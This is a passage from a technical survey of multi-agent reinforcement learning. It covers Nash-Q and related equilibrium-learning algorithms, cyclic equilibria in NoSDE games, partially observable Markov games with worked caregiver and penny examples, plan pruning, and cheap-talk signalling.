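| Algorithm | Value of state s to agent i |
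|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | The minimax value of agent i's own Q-values in s |
| Nash-Q | Agent i's payoff in a Nash equilibrium of the matrix game that all the agents' Q-values form in s |
| Friend-Q | Agent i's highest Q-value in s over all joint actions |
| Foe-Q | The same as minimax-Q |
| Correlated-Q | Agent i's payoff in a correlated equilibrium of the same matrix game as in Nash-Q |

Junling Hu and Michael Wellman introduced Nash-Q in 1998. Each agent keeps a Q-table for every agent, so it must observe everyone's rewards and actions. Hu and Wellman's original convergence proof relied on a lemma that the update is a contraction. In *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Bowling gave a counterexample to the lemma and repaired the proof with stronger assumptions.

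The update is well behaved in two kinds of matrix game, because in both an agent's equilibrium payoff cannot change by more than the entries in its payoff table do. In the first kind, some joint action gives every agent its highest possible payoff, so the equilibrium payoff is the largest entry in the agent's table. In the second, the equilibrium is a saddle point, meaning that an agent loses nothing if the others deviate from it, and the equilibrium payoff is the agent's minimax value.

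Every matrix game that arises during learning must satisfy the same condition. The example in the previous section in which player 1 gets c for playing Top shows why. With c = 0.01, Top gives both players their highest payoff, and with c = −0.01, the equilibrium is a saddle point. Each game satisfies one of the conditions, but player 2's payoff falls from 10 in the first game to 0 in the second.

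Shoham and colleagues thought that a game was extremely unlikely to satisfy these conditions throughout learning, and that it would be hard to check in advance whether it did. They could find few natural examples other than zero-sum and common-reward games. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) notes that value iteration may not contract even with a shared reward.

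Nash-Q sometimes converges even when the conditions don't hold. Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, tested it on two grid games in which the matrix games that arose during learning violated the conditions. It always converged in the first game, which had one set of equilibrium Q-values, but sometimes failed to converge in the second, which had three. Nash-Q agents were still more likely than ordinary Q-learning agents to find a jointly optimal path. These results suggest that the conditions are stricter than necessary, but that having several equilibria does make convergence harder.

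Bowling and Veloso explain why agents cannot simply learn first and choose an equilibrium afterwards. The equilibrium chosen in one state determines that state's value, which affects the equilibria of every state that leads to it. The number of equilibria can also grow exponentially with the number of states.

In *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, Littman (2001) split Nash-Q into two simpler algorithms. An agent uses Friend-Q if it assumes the others will help it, and Foe-Q if it assumes they will oppose it. Both algorithms need only the agent's own Q-table and always converge, but the values they converge to may be wrong. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, Friend-Q learns a value of 0, because the agent's best outcome is to defect while the other cooperates. If both agents use Friend-Q, both defect and get −3. Foe-Q correctly learns −3, but in the game where two agents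 get 10 for matching, it would learn a value of only 5. Friend-Q learns 10 in that game, but does not determine whether the agents should both choose A or both choose B.

Correlated-Q, which Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall published in 2003, uses correlated equilibria instead. A correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution over actions in which no agent gains by deviating, even after learning which action the distribution assigned it. This condition rules out some CCEs, such as the random ties in rock-paper-scissors. Linear programming can find correlated equilibria, but there are usually many, so the agents need a rule for choosing one. The utilitarian rule, for example, picks one with the largest total payoff.

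*Correlated Q-Learning* (Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich, 2005) reports that its algorithm learned equilibrium policies in a standard set of test games. The paper proves convergence only for certain variants, in zero-sum and common-reward games. As with Nash-Q, the proofs do not cover the general case that motivated the algorithm.

### What the algorithms were for

Shoham and colleagues thought the problem was the goal itself. Researchers judged an algorithm by whether agents that all used it would converge to a Nash equilibrium, and rarely explained why this mattered. If a game has several equilibria, the agents need an outside source to select one. But that source could coordinate the agents directly, so it is unclear what learning adds. This dependence is explicit in Correlated-Q, where the agents need a shared random signal. Shoham and colleagues saw no reason to expect that the signal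 in the computed equilibrium would be available to the agents.

They proposed that researchers should say which of four questions they were trying to answer:

- How do people learn when others are learning too?
- How can a designer who controls all the agents, but cannot compute a good joint policy directly, get them to learn one?
- Which learning rules are in equilibrium with each other, so that no agent would gain by switching to a different rule?
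- What is the best way for one agent to learn, given the kinds of agents it is likely to meet?

They preferred the last question for AI and illustrated it with a trading competition in which teams entered automated agents. None of the agents computed a Nash equilibrium. Most concentrated on predicting prices, which they treated as external events.

The critique applies most strongly to an agent that meets unfamiliar agents, since nothing ensures that they will play their part in an equilibrium. It is weaker for a designer who controls every agent and can tell them which equilibrium to choose. But even such a designer could not rely on the algorithms above to find a stationary equilibrium, for a reason unrelated to equilibrium selection.

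### A game that Q-values cannot solve

Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005), in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, constructed a game with two states and deterministic transitions. Only player 1 chooses an action in state 1, and only player 2 chooses in state 2. The player who is choosing can either stay in the current state or switch to the other state, where the other player chooses. The discount factor is 3/4.

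| Choice | Reward to player 1 | Reward to player 2 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 1 sends | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Player 2 sends | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A player that always keeps the move gets 1 + 3/4 + (3/4)² + … = 4. If player 2 always keeps, player 1 does better by sending, which is worth 9. If player 1 always sends, player 2 prefers to send as well, since that is worth 5.14. But then player 1 prefers to keep, because passing the move back and forth earns it nothing. Once player 1 keeps, player 2 gets nothing by sending and goes back to keeping. So no pair of deterministic stationary policies is an equilibrium. Games of this type are called NoSDE (pronounced "nasty") games, for "no stationary deterministic equilibrium".

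This is surprising because the players take turns and see everything, so neither has to guess the other's simultaneous move, as they would in rock-paper-scissors. A zero-sum game with alternating turns would have a deterministic solution.

Fink's theorem still guarantees a stationary equilibrium, so at least one player must randomize, and in this game both do. Player 1 randomizes only if keeping and sending are equally good, so both must be worth 4. Sending gives player 1 no immediate reward, so state 2 must be worth 4 ÷ 3/4 = 16/3 to player 1. If player 2 keeps, player 1 gets 3 + 3/4 × 16/3 = 7. If player 2 sends, player 1 gets 3/4 × 4 = 3. The average is 16/3 only if player 2 sends with probability 5/12. The same calculation for player 2 shows that player 1 must send with probability 2/3. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that every NoSDE game has exactly one stationary equilibrium, so the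 agents here do not have to choose between several.

Now change the game by adding 0.25 to four of the rewards: player 1's for its own sending and for player 2's keeping, and player 2's for its own sending and for player 1's keeping. Solving the new game in the same way gives a different equilibrium with identical Q-values:

| | Original game | Changed game |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's Q-values in state 1 (keep, send) | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
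| Player 1's Q-values in state 2 (keep, send) | 7, 3 | 7, 3 |
| Player 2's Q-values in state 1 (keep, send) | 4, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Player 2's Q-values in state 2 (keep, send) | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Probability that player 1 sends | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Probability that player 2 sends | 5/12 | 1/2 |

Zinkevich and colleagues prove that every NoSDE game has a counterpart with the same Q-values but a different equilibrium policy. An algorithm that computes its policy from the Q-values alone must give the same answer for both games, so it is wrong in at least one of them.

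The problem comes from considering each state separately. In state 1, only player 1 has a choice, and its two Q-values are equal, so every mixture of keeping and sending is a best reply. The correct mixture makes player 2 indifferent in state 2, and it cannot be determined from the Q-values for state 1. Minimax-Q avoids this problem because a player in a zero-sum game can use any mixture that secures the minimax value in the current state.

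The state values would supply the missing information. Player 2's value in state 1 is 16/3 in the original game and 5 in the changed one, and only one mixture of 4 and 6 produces each number. Zinkevich and colleagues mention that an algorithm could store both kinds of value and use them together, but they knew of none that did.

### Cyclic equilibria

Value iteration on the original game never converges. Suppose all values start at 0. In the first round, both players keep, since keeping gives a reward of 1 and sending gives 0. State 2 is now worth 3 to player 1, so player 1 sends in the second round, because sending is worth 2.25 and keeping is worth 1.75. In the third round player 2 also switches to sending, and in the fourth player 1 goes back to keeping. The choices repeat every five rounds from then on. The authors prove that, from this starting point, no rule for picking an equilibrium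 from the Q-values makes the iteration converge to the stationary equilibrium.

They suggest using the cycle itself as the solution. Value iteration works backwards in time, so each round's choice is the best reply if the players go on to follow the choices from the rounds before it. Playing the cycle in reverse order therefore gives an equilibrium. In this game it looks as follows:

| Round of the cycle | Player 1, if in state 1 | Player 2, if in state 2 |
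|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps | Keeps |
| 2 | Keeps | Keeps |
| 3 | Keeps | Sends |
| 4 | Sends | Sends |
| 5 | Sends | Keeps |

Play soon falls into a regular pattern. Player 1 sends the move to player 2 in round 4. Player 2 keeps it for three rounds, giving player 1 a reward of 3 in each, and returns it in round 3 of the next cycle. Player 2 is willing to return it because player 1 will immediately send it back, which gives player 2 a reward of 3. In the long run, both players do better with this cycle than in the stationary equilibrium. Player 1 averages 1.8 per round instead of about 1.21, and player 2 averages 1.2 instead of about 1.13.

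To follow a cyclic policy, the players need to know only which round of the cycle they are in, and they must agree on it. They do not react to past actions, as they would if they cooperated until someone defected. Cycles can be extremely long. Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich (2006), in a talk also titled *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, describe a similar game in which each player can quit or pass the move on. Its cycle has 4 rounds with a discount factor of 2/3, 8 rounds with 0.9, and 693,149 rounds with 0.999999. One player gets 1 by quitting and 2 if the other quits, so it will wait until discounting would halve the later reward.

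Zinkevich and colleagues also ran value iteration on randomly generated games with a discount factor of 0.75. When players took turns, it settled into a cycle of at most 100 rounds in 99.99% of games. When two players moved simultaneously, with 10 states and 3 actions each, there were 26% of games in which none of the rules they tried converged to a stationary equilibrium. The utilitarian rule reached a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time. The failures therefore occur in random games as well as specially designed ones, though random rewards and transitions may not resemble those of practical problems.

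Later researchers looked for methods that store more than one Q-value per joint action. In *Solving Stochastic Games*, Mac Dermed and Isbell (2009) replaced each value with the set of all payoffs the players could achieve from that point.

Kash, Sullins and Hofmann (2020), in *Combining No-regret and Q-learning*, returned to the original stationary equilibrium. They ran a separate no-regret learner in each state, which chose its actions from the accumulated past Q-values instead of only the latest ones. Four of the six learning rules they tried settled on the wrong average policy. The other two reached the correct probability of 2/3 for player 1 in both its average and its current policy. One of these rules counts the most recent values more than once. Its current policy converged only when it counted them three or more times, although the theory for matrix games recommends twice. Kash and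 colleagues have no proof that either rule works in Markov games generally, and each agent in their experiments had access to the other's current policy.

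## Giving each agent its own observations, 2002 to 2004

Every agent sees the full state in all the Markov games described so far. In a POMG, each agent instead receives its own observation, which may reveal only part of the state.

Game theorists had studied hidden information since at least 1953, when Harold Kuhn published his work on extensive-form games, which represent play as a tree of moves. Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein (2002) analyzed teams whose members have private observations but a common reward. Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, gave an exact algorithm for games in which each agent has its own reward. They called these games partially observable stochastic games (POSGs), another name for POMGs.

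### The definition

A POMG consists of:

- a finite set of agents, numbered 1 to n
- a finite set of states
- an initial distribution b₀, which gives the probability of starting in each state
- a finite set of actions for each agent
- a finite set of observations for each agent
- a function P(s′, o | s, a), which gives the probability that joint action a in state s leads to state s′ and joint observation o
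- a reward function Rᵢ(s, a) for each agent i
- a horizon H, the number of rounds, or a discount factor γ if play never ends

The joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) lists what every agent does, and the joint observation o = (o₁, …, oₙ) lists what every agent observes. One round proceeds as follows:

1. The game is in state s, which no agent sees. All agents choose their actions simultaneously, each using only its own history.
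2. Each agent i receives the reward Rᵢ(s, a).
3. The environment draws the next state s′ and the joint observation o from P.
4. Each agent i sees its own part oᵢ and adds it, with its own action, to its history.

The textbook chapter *State Uncertainty* (2022) gives the example of two caregivers and a baby. The baby is either hungry or sated, and the caregivers hear only whether it is crying, which is an unreliable sign of hunger. Each can feed the baby, sing to it or ignore it. Feeding the baby lowers a caregiver's reward by 5, or by 2.5 if both do it. Each caregiver wants the baby to be fed but would rather the other did it.

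Some papers change the order of events. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (Liu, Szepesvári and Jin, 2022), agents observe before they act, so even the first action can depend on an observation.

### Two ways to write observations

In Hansen and colleagues' notation, observations are random, can depend on the actions, and can be correlated across agents. Papers on deep learning often use a deterministic function O(s, i) instead, which gives agent i's view of state s. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) uses it for a game in which players gather berries on a grid and see their surroundings as pixels. The function needs i as well as s because, in some of the paper's experiments, a player that eats a forbidden berry changes colour in everyone's view except its own.

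The deterministic notation can describe the same games, although it looks more restrictive. Adding the latest joint observation to the state lets O(s, i) pick out agent i's part, but this requires a larger set of states.

In both notations, an agent sees the other agents' actions only if its own observations reveal them. The players in Köster and colleagues' work have to recognize from the pixels what the others are doing.

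An agent can also infer something about the state from its own reward. In the berry game, one type of berry is poisonous. The poison takes effect 100 steps after a player eats one, and from then on each berry earns the player 1 point instead of 4. The player can infer from the smaller reward that it has eaten poison, whatever its view shows. A policy that depends only on the view cannot use this information. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by making each agent's reward a function of its own observation. In Hansen and colleagues' model, a modeller who wants agents to react to their rewards has to include those rewards in the observations.

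### How much an agent remembers

Finite-window policies use the last k observations and actions, for some fixed k. They fall between memoryless policies, which use only the latest observation, and history-dependent policies, which can use everything since the start.

For a memoryless agent, it matters whether it randomizes once or at every step. Suppose an agent passes two junctions that look the same and must turn left at the first and right at the second. If it remembers its first turn, it can always succeed. A memoryless agent that turns left with probability p at each junction succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. If it instead tosses a coin once at the start to choose between "always left" and "always right", it never succeeds.

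Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2008), in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, use finite-state controllers, which have a fixed number of memory states and a rule for moving between them after each observation. Memoryless and finite-window policies are special cases. A controller can also retain one important fact indefinitely, which a window cannot do. (Some of the learning algorithms with guarantees in a later section use finite windows.)

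### Equilibrium over histories

Let πᵢ be agent i's policy and π₋ᵢ the policies of all the others. The value of a joint policy to agent i is its expected total reward,

Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ],

with γ = 1 if the game has a fixed horizon and no discounting. The expectation covers the initial state, the transitions, the observations and any randomness in the policies.

A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if the agents randomize independently and

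Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)

for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′, including those that use the whole history. If no memoryless policy would improve an agent's value but one with memory would, the joint policy is not an equilibrium in this sense. The definition of a coarse correlated equilibrium carries over in the same way, with policies in place of actions.

A simplified version of the caregiver example shows how to find an equilibrium. Suppose the game lasts one round, the baby is equally likely to be hungry or sated, and each caregiver listens separately before acting. A caregiver hears crying with probability 0.8 if the baby is hungry and 0.2 if the baby is sated. Each caregiver then either feeds the baby or ignores it. If the baby is hungry and nobody feeds it, both caregivers lose 10.

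A deterministic policy must specify an action for each of the two observations, so each caregiver has four. Feeding the baby after hearing nothing is never worthwhile. The baby is then hungry with probability only 0.2, so ignoring it costs at most 2 on average, while feeding it costs at least 2.5. This leaves two policies for each caregiver, with these average losses for the row caregiver and the column caregiver respectively:

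| | Feeds if it hears crying | Never feeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Feeds if it hears crying** | 1.85, 1.85 | 3.5, 1 |
| **Never feeds** | 1, 3.5 | 5, 5 |

In each of the two deterministic equilibria, one caregiver does all the feeding and the other does none. The pair would lose less in total if both responded to crying (3.7 instead of 4.5), but then either could reduce its own loss by stopping. In a third equilibrium, each caregiver follows the first policy with probability 0.64 and the second with 0.36.

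The same method works for any finite horizon. An agent has finitely many possible histories, and hence finitely many deterministic plans that assign an action to each. Make a matrix game in which every plan is an action and the payoffs are the values Vᵢ. This game is finite, so it has a Nash equilibrium if the agents may randomize over plans. To calculate the payoffs, one can work down the plans:

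Uᵢ(π, s) = Rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′,ₒ P(s′, o | s, a) Uᵢ(π(o), s′).

Here a is the first joint action in the plans, and π(o) is what remains of the plans after each agent follows the branch for its own observation. Agent i's payoff is the average of Uᵢ(π, s) over the initial distribution.

In the resulting equilibrium, each agent draws a complete plan at random at the start. Kuhn proved that an agent with perfect recall, one that never forgets its own past actions and observations, can get the same results by randomizing separately at each step. Buffet, Dibangoye and colleagues (2020), in *On Bellman's Optimality Principle for zs-POSGs*, point out that his theorem applies here because a finite-horizon POSG is equivalent to an extensive-form game with imperfect information and perfect recall. (A game tree can represent simultaneous moves by having one agent move first and hiding its move from the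 other.) The two-junction example shows that the two ways of randomizing can give different results for agents that forget.

### Games without a last round

If the game has no last round, an agent has infinitely many possible histories, so the matrix would be infinite. Discounting limits how much this matters because it shrinks the rewards of later rounds. Suppose no reward exceeds M in absolute value, and the agents play an equilibrium of the game's first H rounds and then act arbitrarily. An agent that deviates cannot gain in the first H rounds and can gain at most 2Mγᴴ/(1 − γ) in later rounds, so the agents are close to an equilibrium if H is large. Horák and Bošanský (2019) use a similar argument in *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Public Observations* to show that the zero-sum games they study have a value.

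This helps little in practice. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.95, limiting the possible gain to 0.01 takes 162 rounds. By the count of plans below, an agent with two actions and two observations then has 2^(2¹⁶² − 1) deterministic plans.

Solving such games exactly is impossible in general. Buffet and colleagues note that infinite-horizon POSGs are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer certain yes-or-no questions about all of them. Even with a single agent, no algorithm can determine, for every infinite-horizon POMDP and every target, whether some policy's expected return exceeds the target. With discounting, one can calculate upper and lower bounds on the best return and bring them as close together as one likes. But if the best return equals the target, the target never falls outside the bounds, and the calculation never settles the question. For common-reward games,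 Bernstein and colleagues show that finite time and memory are enough to find a solution within any chosen margin of the optimum, although an exactly optimal policy may need infinitely many memory states.

### Why the agents have no common belief

A single agent in a POMDP can replace its history with a belief, which it updates from its own action and observation. In a POMG the next state also depends on the other agents' actions, which the agent may not see. To calculate how likely those actions were, it needs to know the others' policies and what they have observed.

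*HSVI Can Solve Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2022) gives a minimal example. Player 1 secretly turns a penny to heads or tails, and player 2 then chooses heads or tails without seeing it. Player 1 wins 1 if the two match and loses 1 otherwise. The hidden state is player 1's choice. Player 2's history is the same in either case, and the rules of the game don't determine which side is more likely, so player 2's belief has to come entirely from an assumption about player 1's policy.

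If player 2 knows that policy, the difficulty disappears. With the others' policies fixed, an agent faces a POMDP whose hidden state is the pair (s, h₋ᵢ), where h₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' histories. The others' memories have become part of the environment. After agent i takes action aᵢ and observes oᵢ, its new belief is

b′(s′, h₋ᵢ′) ∝ Σₛ P(s′, o | s, a) π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | h₋ᵢ) b(s, h₋ᵢ),

where h₋ᵢ′ is h₋ᵢ with the others' latest actions a₋ᵢ and observations o₋ᵢ added. The symbol ∝ means that one divides the results by their total so that they add up to 1.

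Consider a caregiver that has just heard crying. Its belief covers both the baby and what the other caregiver heard:

| | Other heard crying | Other heard nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Baby is hungry** | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| **Baby is sated** | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The baby is hungry with probability 0.8, but the best action also depends on the other caregiver's policy. If the other caregiver never feeds the baby, the expected penalty is 8 for ignoring it and 5 for feeding it. If the other feeds whenever it hears crying, the expected penalty for ignoring the baby falls to 1.6, because the baby goes hungry only if the other heard nothing, while the penalty for feeding it is 3.3. Evaluating an action therefore requires the whole table, not just the probability that the baby is hungry.

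An agent can calculate its best reply in this way, but an equilibrium requires every policy to be a best reply at once. Each caregiver's decision depends on what the other is likely to do, which depends on what the other thinks the first is likely to do, and so on, a structure researchers call nested beliefs. The caregiver that heard crying thinks there is a 68% chance that the other did too. The other puts the chance that the first heard crying at 68% if it heard crying itself, and at 32% if it didn't. Over several rounds, each agent must also consider how the others have interpreted and reacted to all their earlier observations.

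Solving the game backwards from the last round can also fail to find an equilibrium. In the penny game, suppose player 1 has chosen each side with probability 1/2. Both of player 2's choices then earn 0 on average, so always choosing heads is optimal in the second round. But it is not part of an equilibrium, because player 1 would respond by choosing heads every time. In equilibrium, player 2 must also choose each side with probability 1/2, which can't be determined from the second round alone. Algorithms based on Q-values failed for the same reason in the keep-or-send game, even though the agents saw the state.

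### Ways around nested beliefs

Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced the interactive POMDP in 2004. It represents nested beliefs explicitly and cuts them off at a fixed depth. An agent at level 0 treats the others' actions as noise, an agent at level 1 has beliefs about level-0 agents, and so on. The agent chooses its best reply given its beliefs instead of looking for an equilibrium. Seuken and Zilberstein (2005), in *Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents*, object that an agent may mispredict others that reason more deeply than it does. They suspect that for any fixed level there are problems in which the agent does arbitrarily badly.

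Horák and Bošanský instead restrict the agents' private information. In their two-player zero-sum games, each player has a private state that it sees perfectly, and both players see every signal about either private state. Given the policies, each player can therefore work out exactly what the other believes. A pair of beliefs, one about each player's private state, then replaces the state, and a version of Shapley's contraction applies. They closely approximated the values of games with hundreds of states.

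Buffet and colleagues take the viewpoint of a planner who chooses both players' policies before play begins. The planner can calculate the probability of every combination of state and histories after any number of rounds. This distribution, called the occupancy state, changes predictably once the policies are fixed, so dynamic programming is possible again. Their results are for zero-sum games, where all equilibria from a given occupancy state have the same value. In a general-sum game the equilibria can have different values, which is why Shapley's iteration did not extend to these games.

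Emery-Montemerlo, Gordon and colleagues published *Approximate Solutions for Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Common Payoffs* in 2004, the same year as Hansen and colleagues' paper. They approximated the decisions of robot teams with a series of smaller Bayesian games, in which each agent has some private information and makes one decision, as in the one-round caregiver game.

### Counting the plans

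In principle, the matrix method solves every finite-horizon POMG. The difficulty is the size of the matrix. In Hansen and colleagues' order of events, a plan for t rounds is a tree. It has one action at the root, one for each possible first observation, one for each possible pair of observations, and so on. With |O| observations this makes

1 + |O| + |O|² + … + |O|ᵗ⁻¹ = (|O|ᵗ − 1)/(|O| − 1)

actions to choose. With |A| options for each, the number of plans is |A| raised to this power. The number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of histories.

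With two actions and two observations, a four-round plan contains 15 choices, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 plans. A fifth round raises this to 2³¹, or more than two billion. Plans don't need to branch on the agent's own past actions, because a deterministic agent can work those out from its observations. A memoryless agent that always has an observation to react to has only four deterministic policies, however many rounds there are.

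### Building plans and pruning them

Hansen and colleagues' algorithm avoids listing all these plans by discarding bad ones while they are still short. Each agent has a belief over the state and the other agents' future plans. These plans can replace the others' histories, which matter only through their effect on what the others will do.

The algorithm starts from the last round and works backwards:

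1. List every plan that lasts one round. Each is a single action.
2. Make longer plans by combining every possible first action with every way of assigning one of the existing plans to each observation. If an agent has |Q| plans, this gives |A| × |Q|^|O| new ones.
3. Calculate the value of each new plan for every state and every combination of the other agents' new plans.
4. Remove a plan if some mixture of the same agent's other plans does at least as well in all of these cases. A linear program can check this.
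5. Repeat step 4 for each agent in turn until no more plans can go, and then return to step 2.

The agents take turns removing plans because each removal leaves the others with fewer possibilities to consider. A plan may have been worth keeping only as a reply to another that has since been removed. Removing a short plan also rules out every longer plan that would have contained it.

Hansen and colleagues tested the algorithm on two nodes that share a communication channel. In each round, a node with a message can send it or wait. If exactly one node sends, the message gets through and both nodes earn 1. If both send, the messages collide and stay where they are. Each node can hold one message. After a successful transmission, the chance of a new message arriving is 0.9 for the first node and 0.1 for the second. Each node receives only a noisy signal of whether a message got through. This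 is a common-reward game with five states, two actions and two observations per node. The plan counts below come from Seuken and Zilberstein:

| Rounds | Possible plans per node | Possible pairs of plans | Plans kept per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 64 | 6 |
| 3 | 128 | 16,384 | 20 |
| 4 | 32,768 | about 1.1 billion | 300 |
| 5 | 2,147,483,648 | about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | Not reached |

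On a machine with 2 gigabytes of memory, the algorithm could compute plans for three rounds without pruning. With pruning, it reached four rounds and kept about 1% of the possible plans. If both nodes start with a message, the best pair of four-round plans earns 3.89 on average, out of a possible 4.

One extra round is a modest gain, and a fifth round was far from feasible. The algorithm would first have had to build 2 × 300² = 180,000 plans for each node. Each plan needs a value for every combination of a state and a plan of the other node, or about 160 billion numbers per node.

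The algorithm does not use the initial distribution, so it prunes fewer plans than it otherwise could. In the caregiver game, feeding the baby after hearing nothing is a mistake if the baby is equally likely to be hungry or sated. But the algorithm would keep the plan of always feeding the baby, because that plan is best if the baby is certainly hungry and the other caregiver never helps. Hansen and colleagues left open whether a multi-agent algorithm could search forward from a known starting point, as some POMDP algorithms do.

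With a common reward, at least one optimal joint plan always survives the pruning, so the best remaining combination is optimal. Pruning does not determine which plans the agents should choose when they have individual rewards. For example, both policies in the caregiver table would survive, since each is the best reply to the other. *State Uncertainty* adds a final step that finds a Nash equilibrium of the matrix game made from the surviving plans. This is also an equilibrium of the full game, because no removed plan can do better than the best remaining one.

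Pruning can remove other equilibria, however. Suppose agent 1 earns the same whatever it does, while agent 2 earns 10 if agent 1 chooses A and nothing if it chooses B. Because A is no better than B for agent 1, the algorithm may remove A, and with it every equilibrium in which agent 2 earns anything. Removing only strictly worse plans would avoid this, but Hansen and colleagues found that this rule can also eliminate longer plans that are not strictly worse. A longer plan may contain a bad continuation that is never reached, such as a threat the agent never has to carry out. That continuation does not make the longer plan worse, but the algorithm would already have removed it as a short plan.

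### Hidden states and unknown rules

Hansen and colleagues' algorithm needs to know every transition probability and reward function. Its agents have imperfect information, meaning that they know the rules of the game but not everything that has happened in it. Poker players are in this position. Agents have incomplete information if they do not know the rules, including what the other agents want. The two are independent of each other:

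| | Agents know the rules | Agents do not know the rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents see the state** | Shapley's iteration | Minimax-Q |
| **The state is hidden** | Hansen and colleagues' dynamic program | Köster and colleagues' berry gatherers |

Game theorists often turn incomplete information into imperfect information, a method that John Harsanyi introduced in 1967. They imagine that chance picks the rules from a list of possibilities at the start and that the agents don't see the result. In a POMG, the choice of rules becomes part of the hidden state. The agents must then begin with a list of possible rules and a probability for each, which learning agents usually don't have. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that start without knowing what their observations mean, what their actions do, or that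 the other moving things around them have goals.

Not knowing the rules is a much greater handicap when the state is also hidden. Consider a lock that opens after the right sequence of ten presses on two buttons. An agent that knows the code can open it without any feedback. An agent that doesn't know the code but sees whether each press was correct needs at most ten failed attempts to find it. An agent with neither the code nor this feedback may have to try all 1,024 sequences, and each additional press doubles that number. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed to find a nearly optimal policy for a POMDP grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

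## Shared, opposed and individual rewards compared

A POMG with a common reward is a decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. The following example keeps the states and observations fixed and compares common, opposed (zero-sum) and individual rewards.

### One signal and three sets of rewards

A hidden state is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. Agent 1 sees the state and sends a signal, either 0 or 1. Agent 2 sees only the signal and guesses the state. Game theorists call this kind of signaling cheap talk because sending a signal has no direct effect on rewards and does not bind agent 1 to anything.

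In honest signalling, agent 1 signals the true state and agent 2 guesses the signalled state. In babbling, agent 1 sends the same signal in both states and agent 2 always guesses 0, which is right 70% of the time.

Suppose first that both agents earn 1 for a correct guess. Honest signalling gives each of them 1, the most they can get, so it is an equilibrium. Babbling gives each of them 0.7 but is also an equilibrium, because agent 1 gains nothing by sending informative signals that agent 2 ignores, and agent 2 gains nothing by listening to a signal that never changes.

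Now suppose that agent 2 earns 1 for a correct guess and agent 1 loses 1. Agent 1 would lie if agent 2 believed its signals, and tell the truth if agent 2 guessed the opposite of each signal. Agent 2 can secure 0.7 by always guessing 0, and agent 1 can keep it from earning more by sending uninformative signals, so agent 2 earns exactly 0.7 in every equilibrium. Agent 1 may reveal a little information in equilibrium, but never enough to improve agent 2's guesses.

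Finally, suppose that both agents earn 1 for a correct guess, and agent 1 earns b more whenever agent 2 guesses 1, right or wrong. Agent 1's reward is then:

| | Agent 2 guesses 0 | Agent 2 guesses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **State is 0** | 1 | b |
| **State is 1** | 0 | 1 + b |

With b = 0.5, agent 1 prefers a correct guess in both states, so honest signalling is an equilibrium. Agent 1 earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 1.15 and agent 2 earns 1. Babbling is still an equilibrium, and it earns each agent 0.7.

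With b = 2, agent 1 prefers a guess of 1 in both states. If one signal made agent 2 more likely to guess 1, agent 1 would always send that signal. The signal would then reveal nothing, and agent 2 would do better to guess 0. In equilibrium, therefore, agent 2 guesses 0 whichever signal it receives, and both agents earn 0.7. *Issues in Communication Game* gives the general condition that cheap talk can convey information only if the sender's preference among the receiver's actions depends on what the sender knows. In this example, that requires b ≤ 1.

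Honest signalling with b = 2 would give agent 1 a reward of 1.6 and agent 2 a reward of 1, so both lose from the lack of trust. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the outcome both prefer is not an equilibrium.

### Partial honesty, commitment and repetition

If the state can take many values, agents with different interests may still communicate imprecisely. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, recounts a result from Crawford and Sobel (1982). The state θ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the receiver picks a number that it wants to be close to θ, while the sender wants it to be close to θ + b. Each loses the square of the distance between the chosen number and its own target. In every equilibrium the sender reveals only which of N intervals contains the state, where N must satisfy 2bN(N − 1) < 1. This allows at most three intervals for b = 0.05, two for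 b = 0.1, and only one, which is babbling, for b = 0.25 or more.

With b = 0.1, the two intervals meet at 0.3, and the receiver picks their midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. A sender that sees exactly 0.3 wants the receiver to pick 0.4. Both midpoints are 0.25 from 0.4, so the sender is indifferent between the two messages. A larger vocabulary would not make communication more precise, because the limit comes from the rewards.

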